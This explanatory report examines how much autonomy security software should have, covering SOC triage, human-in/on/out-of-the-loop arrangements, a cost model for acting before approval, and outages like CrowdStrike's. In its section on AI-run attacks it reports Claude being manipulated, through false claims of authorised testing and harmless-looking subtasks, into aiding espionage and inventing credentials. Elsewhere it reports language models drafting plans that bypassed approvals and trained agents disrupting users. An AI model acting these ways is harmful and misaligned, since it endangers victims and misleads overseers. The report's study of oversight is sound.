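# Human-machine cyber defence: the case for keeping people in the loop, and standards for autonomous security tools

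## How people and software share the work of cyber defence

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computers and networks, detecting those who get in, and limiting and repairing the damage. In larger organisations, much of this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors networks, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. These teams have long relied on software for monitoring. Software can now also respond to attacks by disconnecting a computer or suspending an account without a person's approval, and newer tools based on artificial intelligence (AI) can choose which of these actions to take.

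People in the field disagree about how much security software should do without a person's approval. An attacker may do a great deal of harm while the software waits for approval, but software that does not wait may disconnect the wrong computer, which may be running a payroll or a hospital ward. Arguments about "keeping a human in the loop" are mostly about which actions should need a person's approval.

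### One alert, from detection to recovery

Suppose a university employee opens an attachment, and a program hidden in it starts sending data from her laptop to a server abroad.

Detection can run without people. A central platform collects logs from the laptop's security software, the firewalls and other systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance for practitioners, describes how this platform, called a SIEM (security information and event management), compares the logs with a baseline of ordinary activity and a set of rules. When the laptop's traffic matches a rule, the platform raises an alert that the activity may be an attack. People choose the logs and write the rules beforehand, and they have to keep retuning both as the network changes. Users also report possible attacks themselves. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*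 (Crowley, 2026), which reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, found that 77% of SOCs respond to reports from users, compared with 86% that respond to alerts from security software on individual machines.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert points to a real intrusion or to something harmless that happened to match a rule. Junior ("tier 1") analysts usually do it, and nearly everything they look at is harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where about one in ten thousand daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

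*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the best close-up account of triage. Two of the researchers worked as tier 1 analysts during a 14-month study of a university SOC. For an alert like the one about the laptop, an analyst looks up the foreign server's reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, uses a third system to identify the device at that address, and uses a fourth to find the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Analysts spend most of the time copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making the final judgement.

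The researchers built an agent on a language model to do the lookups and draft the report, and left the decision to the analyst. Over 108 tickets, analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 91% but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action the agent had recommended and closed the case without any, and they never added an action or made one stronger. Some of the disagreement came from local knowledge. Of the 26 alerts the agent called uncertain and the analysts closed as harmless, 15 involved a tunnelling service that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but no system the agent could query recorded it. These figures measure acceptance, not accuracy, because the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its reasoning before they decided. Three experienced analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

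If the laptop alert looks real, a more senior analyst investigates how the intruder got in and what else they accessed. Software helps by searching and summarising. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many valued language models for turning plain-language questions into the SIEM's query language, but others got incorrect queries. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as theft because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. A majority did not want models making the core judgements in incident analysis, though the earliest interviews are nearly two years old and concern weaker models than those now on sale.

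The next step is containment, which limits an attack by, for example, isolating the laptop or suspending its owner's account. Software can do this by itself, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the responses that organisations can automate. The organisation decides whether the software may act alone. The last step is recovery. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025), summarising the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as swiftly restoring affected systems to working order. Software can reinstall the laptop's operating system, but someone still has to judge that the intruder is gone before the owner gets the laptop back.

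### Three kinds of tool

The oldest way to automate containment is to have software run a playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps written in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of isolating the source of a suspicious event. A playbook might isolate a staff laptop and open a ticket every time the security software reports a particular family of malware on it.

A second kind of tool learns its responses by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In each round, the program observes the state of a simulated network, picks an action (isolate a machine, change a firewall rule, wait) and receives a number as its reward. Designers set the reward so that it falls when the attacker advances, and preferably also when the defender interrupts somebody's work. Over many simulated attacks, the program adjusts its policy (the mapping from what it observes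 to what it does) to raise its total reward, so the policy is learned rather than written by a person.

These agents train in simulators because real networks are too slow for training, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). The paper tests the trained agent on a virtual network containing both attackers and ordinary users, with a translation layer that turns real events into the simulator's terms and the agent's choices back into commands. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) identifies two problems with moving an agent from a simulator to a real network. The simulated network differs from the real one, and the designers may have modelled the task itself badly. Ordinary users are easy to leave out of a simulation. An agent trained without them is not penalised for cutting connections indiscriminately,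 so it may defend a real network well while making it useless to the people on it.

The third kind is an agent built on a language model. Banstola's agent works in a typical way. It reads the ticket, then repeatedly works out what information is still missing, calls one function from a fixed list and reads the result, until it can write the report. Every function on the list only reads data, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. If the list also included a function that isolates a computer, the same program would be a defensive agent, which is software that chooses and takes protective actions. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of such agents, accordingly treats recognising suspicious behaviour as a separate problem from deciding which findings may trigger enforcement.

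*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US Army Cyber Institute, compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with agents built on language models. Reinforcement learning agents make quick tactical choices, such as which containment action to take, but work poorly on unfamiliar networks and on anything that depends on context. Language model agents draw on general knowledge and can reason about context.

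### Running a response and choosing one

A playbook is automation because software carries out a decision that people have already made. In autonomous cyber defence, software chooses and carries out protective actions without a person ordering each one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute made much the same distinction in 2023, defining autonomous systems as ones that "independently compose and implement" courses of action.

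A playbook is easier to check beforehand than an agent. A manager can read the laptop playbook in a minute and see that the worst it can do, if the malware report is wrong, is isolate a laptop that should have stayed connected. An agent that takes five steps, each chosen from ten permitted actions, has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences. Reading the list of actions gives the manager little idea which sequence will follow a given alert. She has to test the agent to find out, and the tests will cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

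A response plan can break the rules even when each action in it is acceptable on its own. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had language models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC, where some containment and recovery steps need sign-off. A plan could use only valid actions from the SOC's catalogue and still skip a mandatory step, put steps in the wrong order or bypass an approval. A separate checker with fixed rules removed 466 actions that needed approval and broke the policy, without reducing the plans' coverage of the tasks in the analysts' baseline plans. This result is encouraging for the checker, but it also shows that the models alone produced plans that the SOC's rules forbade.

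### In, on and out of the loop

Take a single action, isolating the laptop.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. The software shows an analyst the evidence, but the laptop stays connected until she approves, and any intruder keeps access to it. With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. It disconnects the laptop at once, and the analyst reconnects it after seeing that its owner is in the middle of an online exam and deciding that the alert was false. With the human out of the loop, people set limits beforehand, such as letting the software disconnect laptops but not servers. No one takes part at the moment of action, so the team may not learn until nine that a laptop was disconnected at three in the morning.

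One product can work in more than one of these ways. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a design that carries out reversible containment once a second program has checked the evidence, but waits for a human operator before making irreversible changes to the network. Banstola's agent gathers evidence without anyone approving each query, and has no power over containment. The term "human in the loop" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says which actions it covers.

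Approving a playbook in advance does not put a human in the loop. Suppose the laptop was isolated by a playbook that the head of the SOC approved in March, and it is now September. The definition requires a human to approve this particular action, but the head of the SOC approved a general rule, at a time when nobody knew about this laptop or this alert. If an analyst is watching when the playbook runs, the human is on the loop. If it runs at three in the morning with nobody watching, the human is out of the loop. The playbook is still not autonomous, because a person chose both the trigger and the response. By contrast, an agent that selects its own response and then waits for permission is autonomous even though a human is in the loop. Approving a playbook involves more human judgement than giving an agent general permission to act, but that judgement goes out of date. A laptop that was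 a spare in March may be doing something important by September, and the playbook will still isolate it.

In the second case, the software notifies the analyst that it will isolate a laptop in 60 seconds unless she objects. This looks like a request for approval, but she has only a veto, because the software will act if she doesn't respond. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave this arrangement its own level on a ten-level scale of automation in 2000; Andrew Clark's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* paraphrases that level as a limited window in which the human can veto. Under the definitions here, the analyst is on the loop if she is there to respond. If the only analyst on shift is busy with another alert, the human is out of the loop, whatever the screen displays. If the request instead lapsed after 60 seconds without her approval and left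 the laptop connected, she would be in the loop.

Oversight is effective only when the overseer has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. An analyst who has a minute to veto an action, and must first make four lookups to learn whose laptop is involved, probably cannot use her veto well. A minute may be enough if the evidence is already in front of her.

### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

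Most security operations centres (SOCs) now use AI, and few let it act alone. In the SANS survey of SOCs, which drew 444 responses, Crowley found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. In the rest, analysts mostly used the tools on their own initiative.

Estimates of how many organisations use autonomous AI depend heavily on the question asked. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a second SANS survey, with 536 responses. Among the 78% of respondents whose organisations already used AI for security, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, meaning that it ran with very little oversight. That is about 5% of the whole sample, which included only organisations that used AI or planned to. Even this figure may overstate how many let AI act on their systems unsupervised, since a tool that only summarises logs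 without supervision would also qualify. In the same survey, 39% named automated incident response as a use of AI, but that phrase also covers systems that ask permission before each action.

The most relevant survey question comes from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), for which the security vendor surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders and practitioners. Darktrace reports that human approval is by far the most common arrangement, with 70% letting AI act on that condition, while 14% let it take some remediation actions independently and 13% let it only recommend actions. Among executives, the share reporting independent action rose to 18%, which suggests that some of them think AI has more autonomy than their own staff have seen. A vendor's sample may well lean towards enthusiasts, so 14% is more likely to be too high than too low.

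Satisfaction with AI is lower than the adoption figures might suggest. In a separate survey of roughly 200 SOCs, the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% said some value or none, according to the trade publication The Hacker News (2026).

Research on agents that choose their own containment actions is further from daily use than the surveys are. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, a much easier task than responding to them, and only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *FOE-Dreamer* (November 2026) concludes that no existing approach works on a network with real services, known vulnerabilities and active users. Its own improved agent trains on a testbed with real software and emulated users, which is more realistic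 but still not a company's live network. Language-model agents are more widely used in practice, but in narrow roles. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, who had deployed a model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

The practitioners in those interviews disagreed about whether to go further and let such a model act. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky, but another thought acting late was riskier, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

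## The argument from speed against waiting for human approval

The usual reason for letting defensive software act without approval is that attackers no longer leave time to ask. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. Intruders now spread through a network, or finish stealing from it, before people respond.
2. Damage grows while the software waits for a person to decide.
3. Containing something by mistake costs less than waiting.
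4. Therefore the software should act first, and people should review its actions afterwards.

Governments take at least the first premise seriously. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents, partly because it expects fully autonomous attacks to leave fewer chances for detection and response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had called for faster containment of intrusions carried out by AI agents. But an organisation can also contain attacks faster by speeding up approval.

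### How fast intruders move and people respond

Several security companies time the intrusions they investigate, usually by measuring breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four minutes in its own customers' incidents from the same year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

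Other companies measure how quickly attackers steal data. Unit 42, the incident response team at Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 750 major cases from October 2024 to September 2025. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, attackers began taking data out within 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

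*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident response firm Mandiant, gives an even shorter time, a median of 22 seconds between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the break-in, so this figure does not measure how quickly attackers move through a network. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

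Average breakout times probably make intruders look faster than they are. If defenders catch an intruder on the first machine, there is no breakout time to record, so the averages are more likely to leave out slow intruders. The companies that publish these averages also sell faster response. Still, even if the true average were an hour, many organisations would not contain an intruder in time. ReliaQuest reports that in 2025 containing an attack took 16 hours on average without automation, and four minutes with its AI agents.

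The gap ReliaQuest reported for 2025, 16 hours without automation and four minutes with it, probably partly reflects which customers had bought automation. For 2024, it had reported 6.3 hours without automation and as little as three minutes with it. People are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the customers still working by hand in 2025 were probably a different and less well-equipped group.

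More importantly, the 16-hour time to contain covers the whole response, including any hours when the alert sits unread, and not just the approval. An analyst who already has the evidence and the authority to act might approve in two minutes, but none of these figures measures that step separately. They support the claim that intruders move faster than most organisations now respond, but they show that intruders are faster than a prepared analyst only in the most extreme cases, since nobody could approve anything in 27 seconds.

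### Attacks run by AI

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, performing several operations per second at peak.

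The campaign is weaker evidence for the argument from speed than it may seem. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the human reviewer took five to twenty minutes. A defender could approve containment within that many hours if an alert fired early and somebody read it. The attackers also kept a human in the loop for their most important decisions, which added a few per cent to the time taken. AI mainly gave them scale, by letting a few people run many intrusions at once.

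The AI also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the campaign from the policy institute IAPS, adds that AI was scaling up attacks on existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and had not made good security controls obsolete.

Later cases were faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who used one stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a breach, investigated by Unit 42, in which AI agents helped the intruder do weeks of work in under ten hours. The quickest of these cases, made public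 in December 2026, was a break-in at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to an AI attack tool, CyberStrikeAI. The intruder planted web shells, small programs for sending commands to a server from elsewhere, on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). An analyst on shift might have stopped part of that attack, but an organisation that takes hours to respond could not have.

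Some practitioners doubt that AI made attackers fast. MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds without AI. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

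MalwareTech also claimed in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, but later reports cast doubt on this. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that a week later, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability". For the argument, the speed of an attack matters more than its cause, because a person cannot approve containment in 27 seconds whether the attacker uses a language model or a short script.

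### What the wait costs

Damage does not grow steadily while the software waits. Let L(t) be the loss that an attack has caused by time t after the alert. If software would contain the attack at time t₁ and a person at a later time t₂, the extra damage from waiting is

D = L(t₂) − L(t₁)

Suppose a ransomware gang breaks into one machine, which triggers an alert, and takes 29 minutes to reach a second. Software acting alone would isolate the first machine four minutes after the alert. If an analyst approves that step after ten minutes, the gang is still on the first machine and the wait adds almost no damage. If she approves it after 16 hours, the gang may have encrypted the whole network.

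D can also be small when the intruder is very slow or very fast. Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an intruder stays before anyone notices, was 14 days in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. If an intruder has already been reading someone's mail for four months, a ten-minute wait for approval adds little harm. A thief who needs only five minutes may finish before either the software or the analyst acts, and containment can then only prevent the thief from returning.

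Waiting does the most harm when an attack is under way and about to become much worse, as with ransomware that has not yet spread. Kutscher describes how ransomware gangs now target backups, login systems and the servers that run other machines, so that the victim must pay or rebuild. He advises treating even routine malware alerts as urgent and cleaning up before an attacker starts working by hand.

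Speed also helps only if the software isolates the right computer or account. MalwareTech describes security operations centres that wipe the computer that raised the alert after the intruder has copied its stored credentials and moved to another one. Isolating the first computer within seconds does not stop the intruder from using those credentials elsewhere. This problem may be common, because 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware, and many intruders logged in with valid accounts.

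### When acting first costs less

Whether containing a machine immediately does less harm than waiting for a person to decide depends on the machine and on how likely the alert is to be real. Let p be the chance that the alert is a real attack, D the extra damage a real attack would do while the person decides, and C the harm done by containing the machine when there is no attack. Assume for now that the person would decide correctly.

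If the software acts at once, the organisation loses C whenever the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the software waits, the organisation loses D whenever the alert is real, so the expected cost is pD. Acting at once is better when (1 − p)C is less than pD, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + D)

For example, an employee whose laptop is isolated by mistake might lose a few hours of work, while isolating a payments server by mistake stops the company from taking money.

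| | Staff laptop | Payments server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of false containment, C | $200 | $500,000 |
| Extra damage from waiting, D | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Act at once if p is above | about 4% | about 83% |
| Expected cost of acting at once, if p is 50% | $100 | $250,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting, if p is 50% | $2,500 | $50,000 |

If each machine has a 50% chance of being under a real attack, the software should isolate the laptop immediately but leave the server connected until a person has checked it. The third premise therefore holds for the laptop but not the server, and no single policy on human approval suits both.

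Faster approval also affects whether immediate action is justified. If the SOC sent analysts the evidence with each request, and this cut the extra damage from waiting in the laptop example from $5,000 to $300, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%. Many alerts that had justified immediate action would no longer do so. An organisation worried about speed can therefore either remove the approval step or shorten it, and speed alone is no reason to prefer removal when shortening is possible.

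Reviewers also make mistakes. Let m be the chance that the reviewer dismisses a real attack, which then costs M instead of D, and let f be the chance that she approves containment of legitimate activity. Acting at once is now better when

p > (1 − f)C / [(1 − f)C + (1 − m)D + mM]

Both kinds of error lower the threshold, as long as a missed attack costs more than a delayed one. If the reviewer for the payments server errs 10% of the time in each direction and a missed attack costs $2 million, the threshold falls from 83% to about 61%. A poor reviewer therefore strengthens the case for acting first, but less so if she also decides when to reconnect machines that the software has isolated, because her mistakes then make acting first more expensive too.

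The probability that an alert is real, p, is the hardest number to find. In the large SOC where about one in ten thousand alerts was linked to a true attack, isolating a laptop in response to a random alert would cost almost $200 on average, while waiting would cost 50 cents. Immediate action therefore makes sense only for alerts that are rarely false.

MalwareTech rejects the case for AI defenders but wants immediate isolation and account lockout for alerts such as credential dumping, in which a program copies stored passwords or their encoded forms from a computer's memory. Ordinary users almost never trigger this alert by accident, and standard endpoint security software can already respond to it without AI. Attackers' AI tools may produce more alerts of this kind, since the NCSC finds their activity noisy and easy to detect. However, the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

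### Delays that faster containment does not shorten

The main objection to the argument from speed is that much of the delay in defence is organisational. In many companies the security operations centre (SOC) cannot order a clean-up. It raises an incident, and other departments discuss what to do. MalwareTech writes that it can take days to get from the alert to a finished clean-up, and that ransomware often strikes after the SOC has declared a critical incident but before anyone has begun to respond. If the clean-up takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs only 29, sorting alerts in milliseconds will not prevent the attack.

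Part of this delay is the wait for permission to contain the attack, and an organisation can remove that part by giving permission in advance. To do so, managers must agree before an attack which machines they are willing to have offline for an hour, a decision they still have to make if they buy faster software.

Permission to isolate computers will not speed up patching or recovery. SiliconANGLE reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers started using newly public exploit code within 48 hours in 88% of the cases CrowdStrike counted, so a company that patches once a month is exposed for weeks. After an attack, someone still has to rebuild the damaged systems, although early containment leaves fewer to rebuild. According to Martin, the NCSC says standard good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

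However, prompt patching cannot stop an attack that arrives before the patch, and Mandiant estimates that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before a patch existed. An organisation therefore still needs other barriers inside its network and a quick response when they fail.

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, took the objection further in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker needs a working exploit or a way to avoid detection. A defender needs a budget for a new server, a time when the business will tolerate patching, or approval for a firewall change that might break something. AI does not remove any of these obstacles. Heaton (2026) recounts these NCSC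 examples in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*.

Chismon also argues that attack suits automation better than defence does. An attacker's software can detect when an exploit has worked, whereas defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A defensive mistake also affects the live systems that the defender is trying to protect, while a failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a person must therefore weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would consider a botched defence that shuts down the company's IT hardly better than an attack, and in that case they would have someone to blame.

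*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had similarly argued a year earlier that attackers who tolerate collateral damage lose less when AI fails. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, the attackers had to do some extra checking when Claude invented credentials, but a defensive agent that invented evidence of an intrusion could cut off a working server.

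This is a good reply to anyone who thinks defenders must automate simply because attackers have, but a less convincing reason to require approval for every action. Although software can't confirm that an intruder has gone, it can confirm that a laptop is offline, and an analyst can reconnect it later. Under the NCSC's own framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one ordinary laptop is low-risk on most of these criteria, while shutting down a payments server is high-risk. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and says that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on that problem as part of Cyber Shield.

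## The argument from context and costly mistakes

Suppose an administrator's account logs in to a hospital's records server at two on a Sunday morning and starts copying the whole database to a computer that has never held it before. The user might be a thief, or the hospital's database team might be moving the records to new hardware during the quietest hours of the week. The logs would look much the same. An email from the head of IT approving the move would show that it was legitimate, but the defensive software has no access to that email. If the software cuts the server off halfway through a legitimate move, the wards lose access to their patients' records and the team has to repair a half-copied database.

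The first argument for keeping people in the loop generalises from cases like this. Legitimate work can look like an attack, and the machine's data often lacks the facts that tell the two apart. Some actions are expensive or hard to undo if they turn out to be wrong. A person who knows the organisation should therefore decide whether to take them. The conclusion covers only those actions, so someone can accept it and still let software isolate laptops without human approval.

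Security companies accept the first premise in their documentation. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* describes a rule that raises an alert when Microsoft's login service locks many accounts, a possible sign that someone is guessing passwords. Its notes list harmless causes, such as scripts that still use an old password and old applications that do not support modern login methods. An analyst who knows that the finance team changed a shared password on Friday can close such an alert in seconds.

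There is less evidence that the deciding facts lie outside the data. The best comes from the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, where the analysts knew about the students' tunnelling service but the agent lacked that information. This is only one SOC, but other organisations probably don't write down everything their staff know either.

### Why most alerts are false

Legitimate events vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector raises an alert on 99% of the malicious events (its detection rate) and on 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Each day it produces

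10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

and the share of alerts that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Someone who hears that the detector catches 99% of attacks may commit the base-rate fallacy by assuming that an alert is 99% likely to be real. Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with formalising this fallacy as an obstacle to sorting alerts.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are real, because it would add only one true alert every ten days. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, raising that share to about 9%, because harmless events cause nearly all the alerts.

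Further evidence also raises the share. Suppose a second check, such as looking up the reputation of the server a computer contacted, supports the alert in 90% of real attacks but in only 1% of false alarms. Suppose also that a third check, on something unrelated, performs equally well.

| | Real attacks left | False alerts left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert only | 9.9 | 1,000 | about 1% |
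| After the second check | 8.9 | 10 | about 47% |
| After the third check | 8.0 | 0.1 | about 99% |

Under the act-or-wait rule, the threshold for acting at once was about 4% for a staff laptop and 83% for a payments server. One extra check is therefore enough for the laptop and two for the server. The drawback is that, by the end, two of the day's ten attacks have been missed.

The table assumes that the checks go wrong for unrelated reasons, but they often go wrong for the same reason. For example, a check on the size of a transfer and a check on its timing will both flag a nightly backup as theft. If the second check confirmed half of the false alerts instead of 1%, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 1% before the check to about 2% after it.

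This arithmetic alone is not an argument for keeping people in the loop. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,010 daily alerts would take 168 hours, the full working day of 21 analysts, and software can look up a server's reputation faster than they can. Ndichu and colleagues also describe tired analysts suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on the tool's own scores. A person is most useful when she has evidence that the software cannot look up, such as the email about the database move.

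### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to a security product crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. An AI decision did not cause the crashes, but the case shows how expensive a mistake by security software can be.

The product was CrowdStrike's Falcon, which runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. Part of the sensor works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions went out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent small files of detection patterns so that the sensor could recognise new attack techniques quickly. It released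 10 to 12 of these updates a day, and the one on 19 July went to all customers in one session.

The fault dated from February, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this detection method listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

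Several layers of checking missed the mismatch:

- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
- A stress test in March passed, and four patterns released in March and April worked, because none of them used the 21st field either.
- The validator, a program that checks each new file before release, relied on the definition and so assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

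At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator passed it. The sensor's code had no check to stop it reading past the end of its list of 20 values, so when it looked for a 21st, it read invalid memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, but Windows computers with a recent sensor that were online in that period could already have received it. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected.

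Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled surgery. Some emergency call centres could still answer the phone but had lost their computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*. *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing record, includes an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost $5.4 billion.

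Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that CrowdStrike's first fix was to start a machine in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file. Many customers were back within hours. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024), and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

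The CrowdStrike outage is not evidence that AI misjudges alerts, or that people with local knowledge judge them better. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers testified that AI made no decision in the process when the committee's chairman asked whether AI or a person had decided to launch the update, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). The detection patterns were also separate from Falcon's AI features, and the sensor did not mistake anybody's work for an attack. GAO, the US government's audit office, attributes the crash to human error.

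It is good evidence about deep privileges. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies work in the kernel because they can see the whole system from there and malware has more trouble disabling them. This makes their products less resilient, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application does. Meyers defended kernel access at the hearing as the industry standard. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview that would let security companies build products that run outside the kernel. This should make crashes less damaging, but it would do little to restrain a defensive agent with permission to suspend accounts, which could lock out a whole company without crashing anything.

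The outage also shows the danger of a shared supplier. CrowdStrike counted 298 of the Fortune 500 as customers. While a mistake by one company's own analyst would affect only that company, a flaw in a shared product can reach all of them within minutes. A widely sold defensive agent that mistook a harmless new program for a threat would have the same reach.

### Legitimate files and accounts that software blocked

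Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, made an error of this kind in 2026, when an update on 30 April led it to mistake legitimate root certificates from the company DigiCert for malware. Windows uses root certificates to check that a website or program really comes from the company it names. According to the security notice *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Defender automatically quarantined the certificates on affected computers, which could make browsers warn people away from genuine websites and stop Windows from verifying genuine software. Microsoft then corrected the update. Notebookcheck reports that computers that automatically installed the correction got their certificates back, while administrators who restricted updates had to check by hand.

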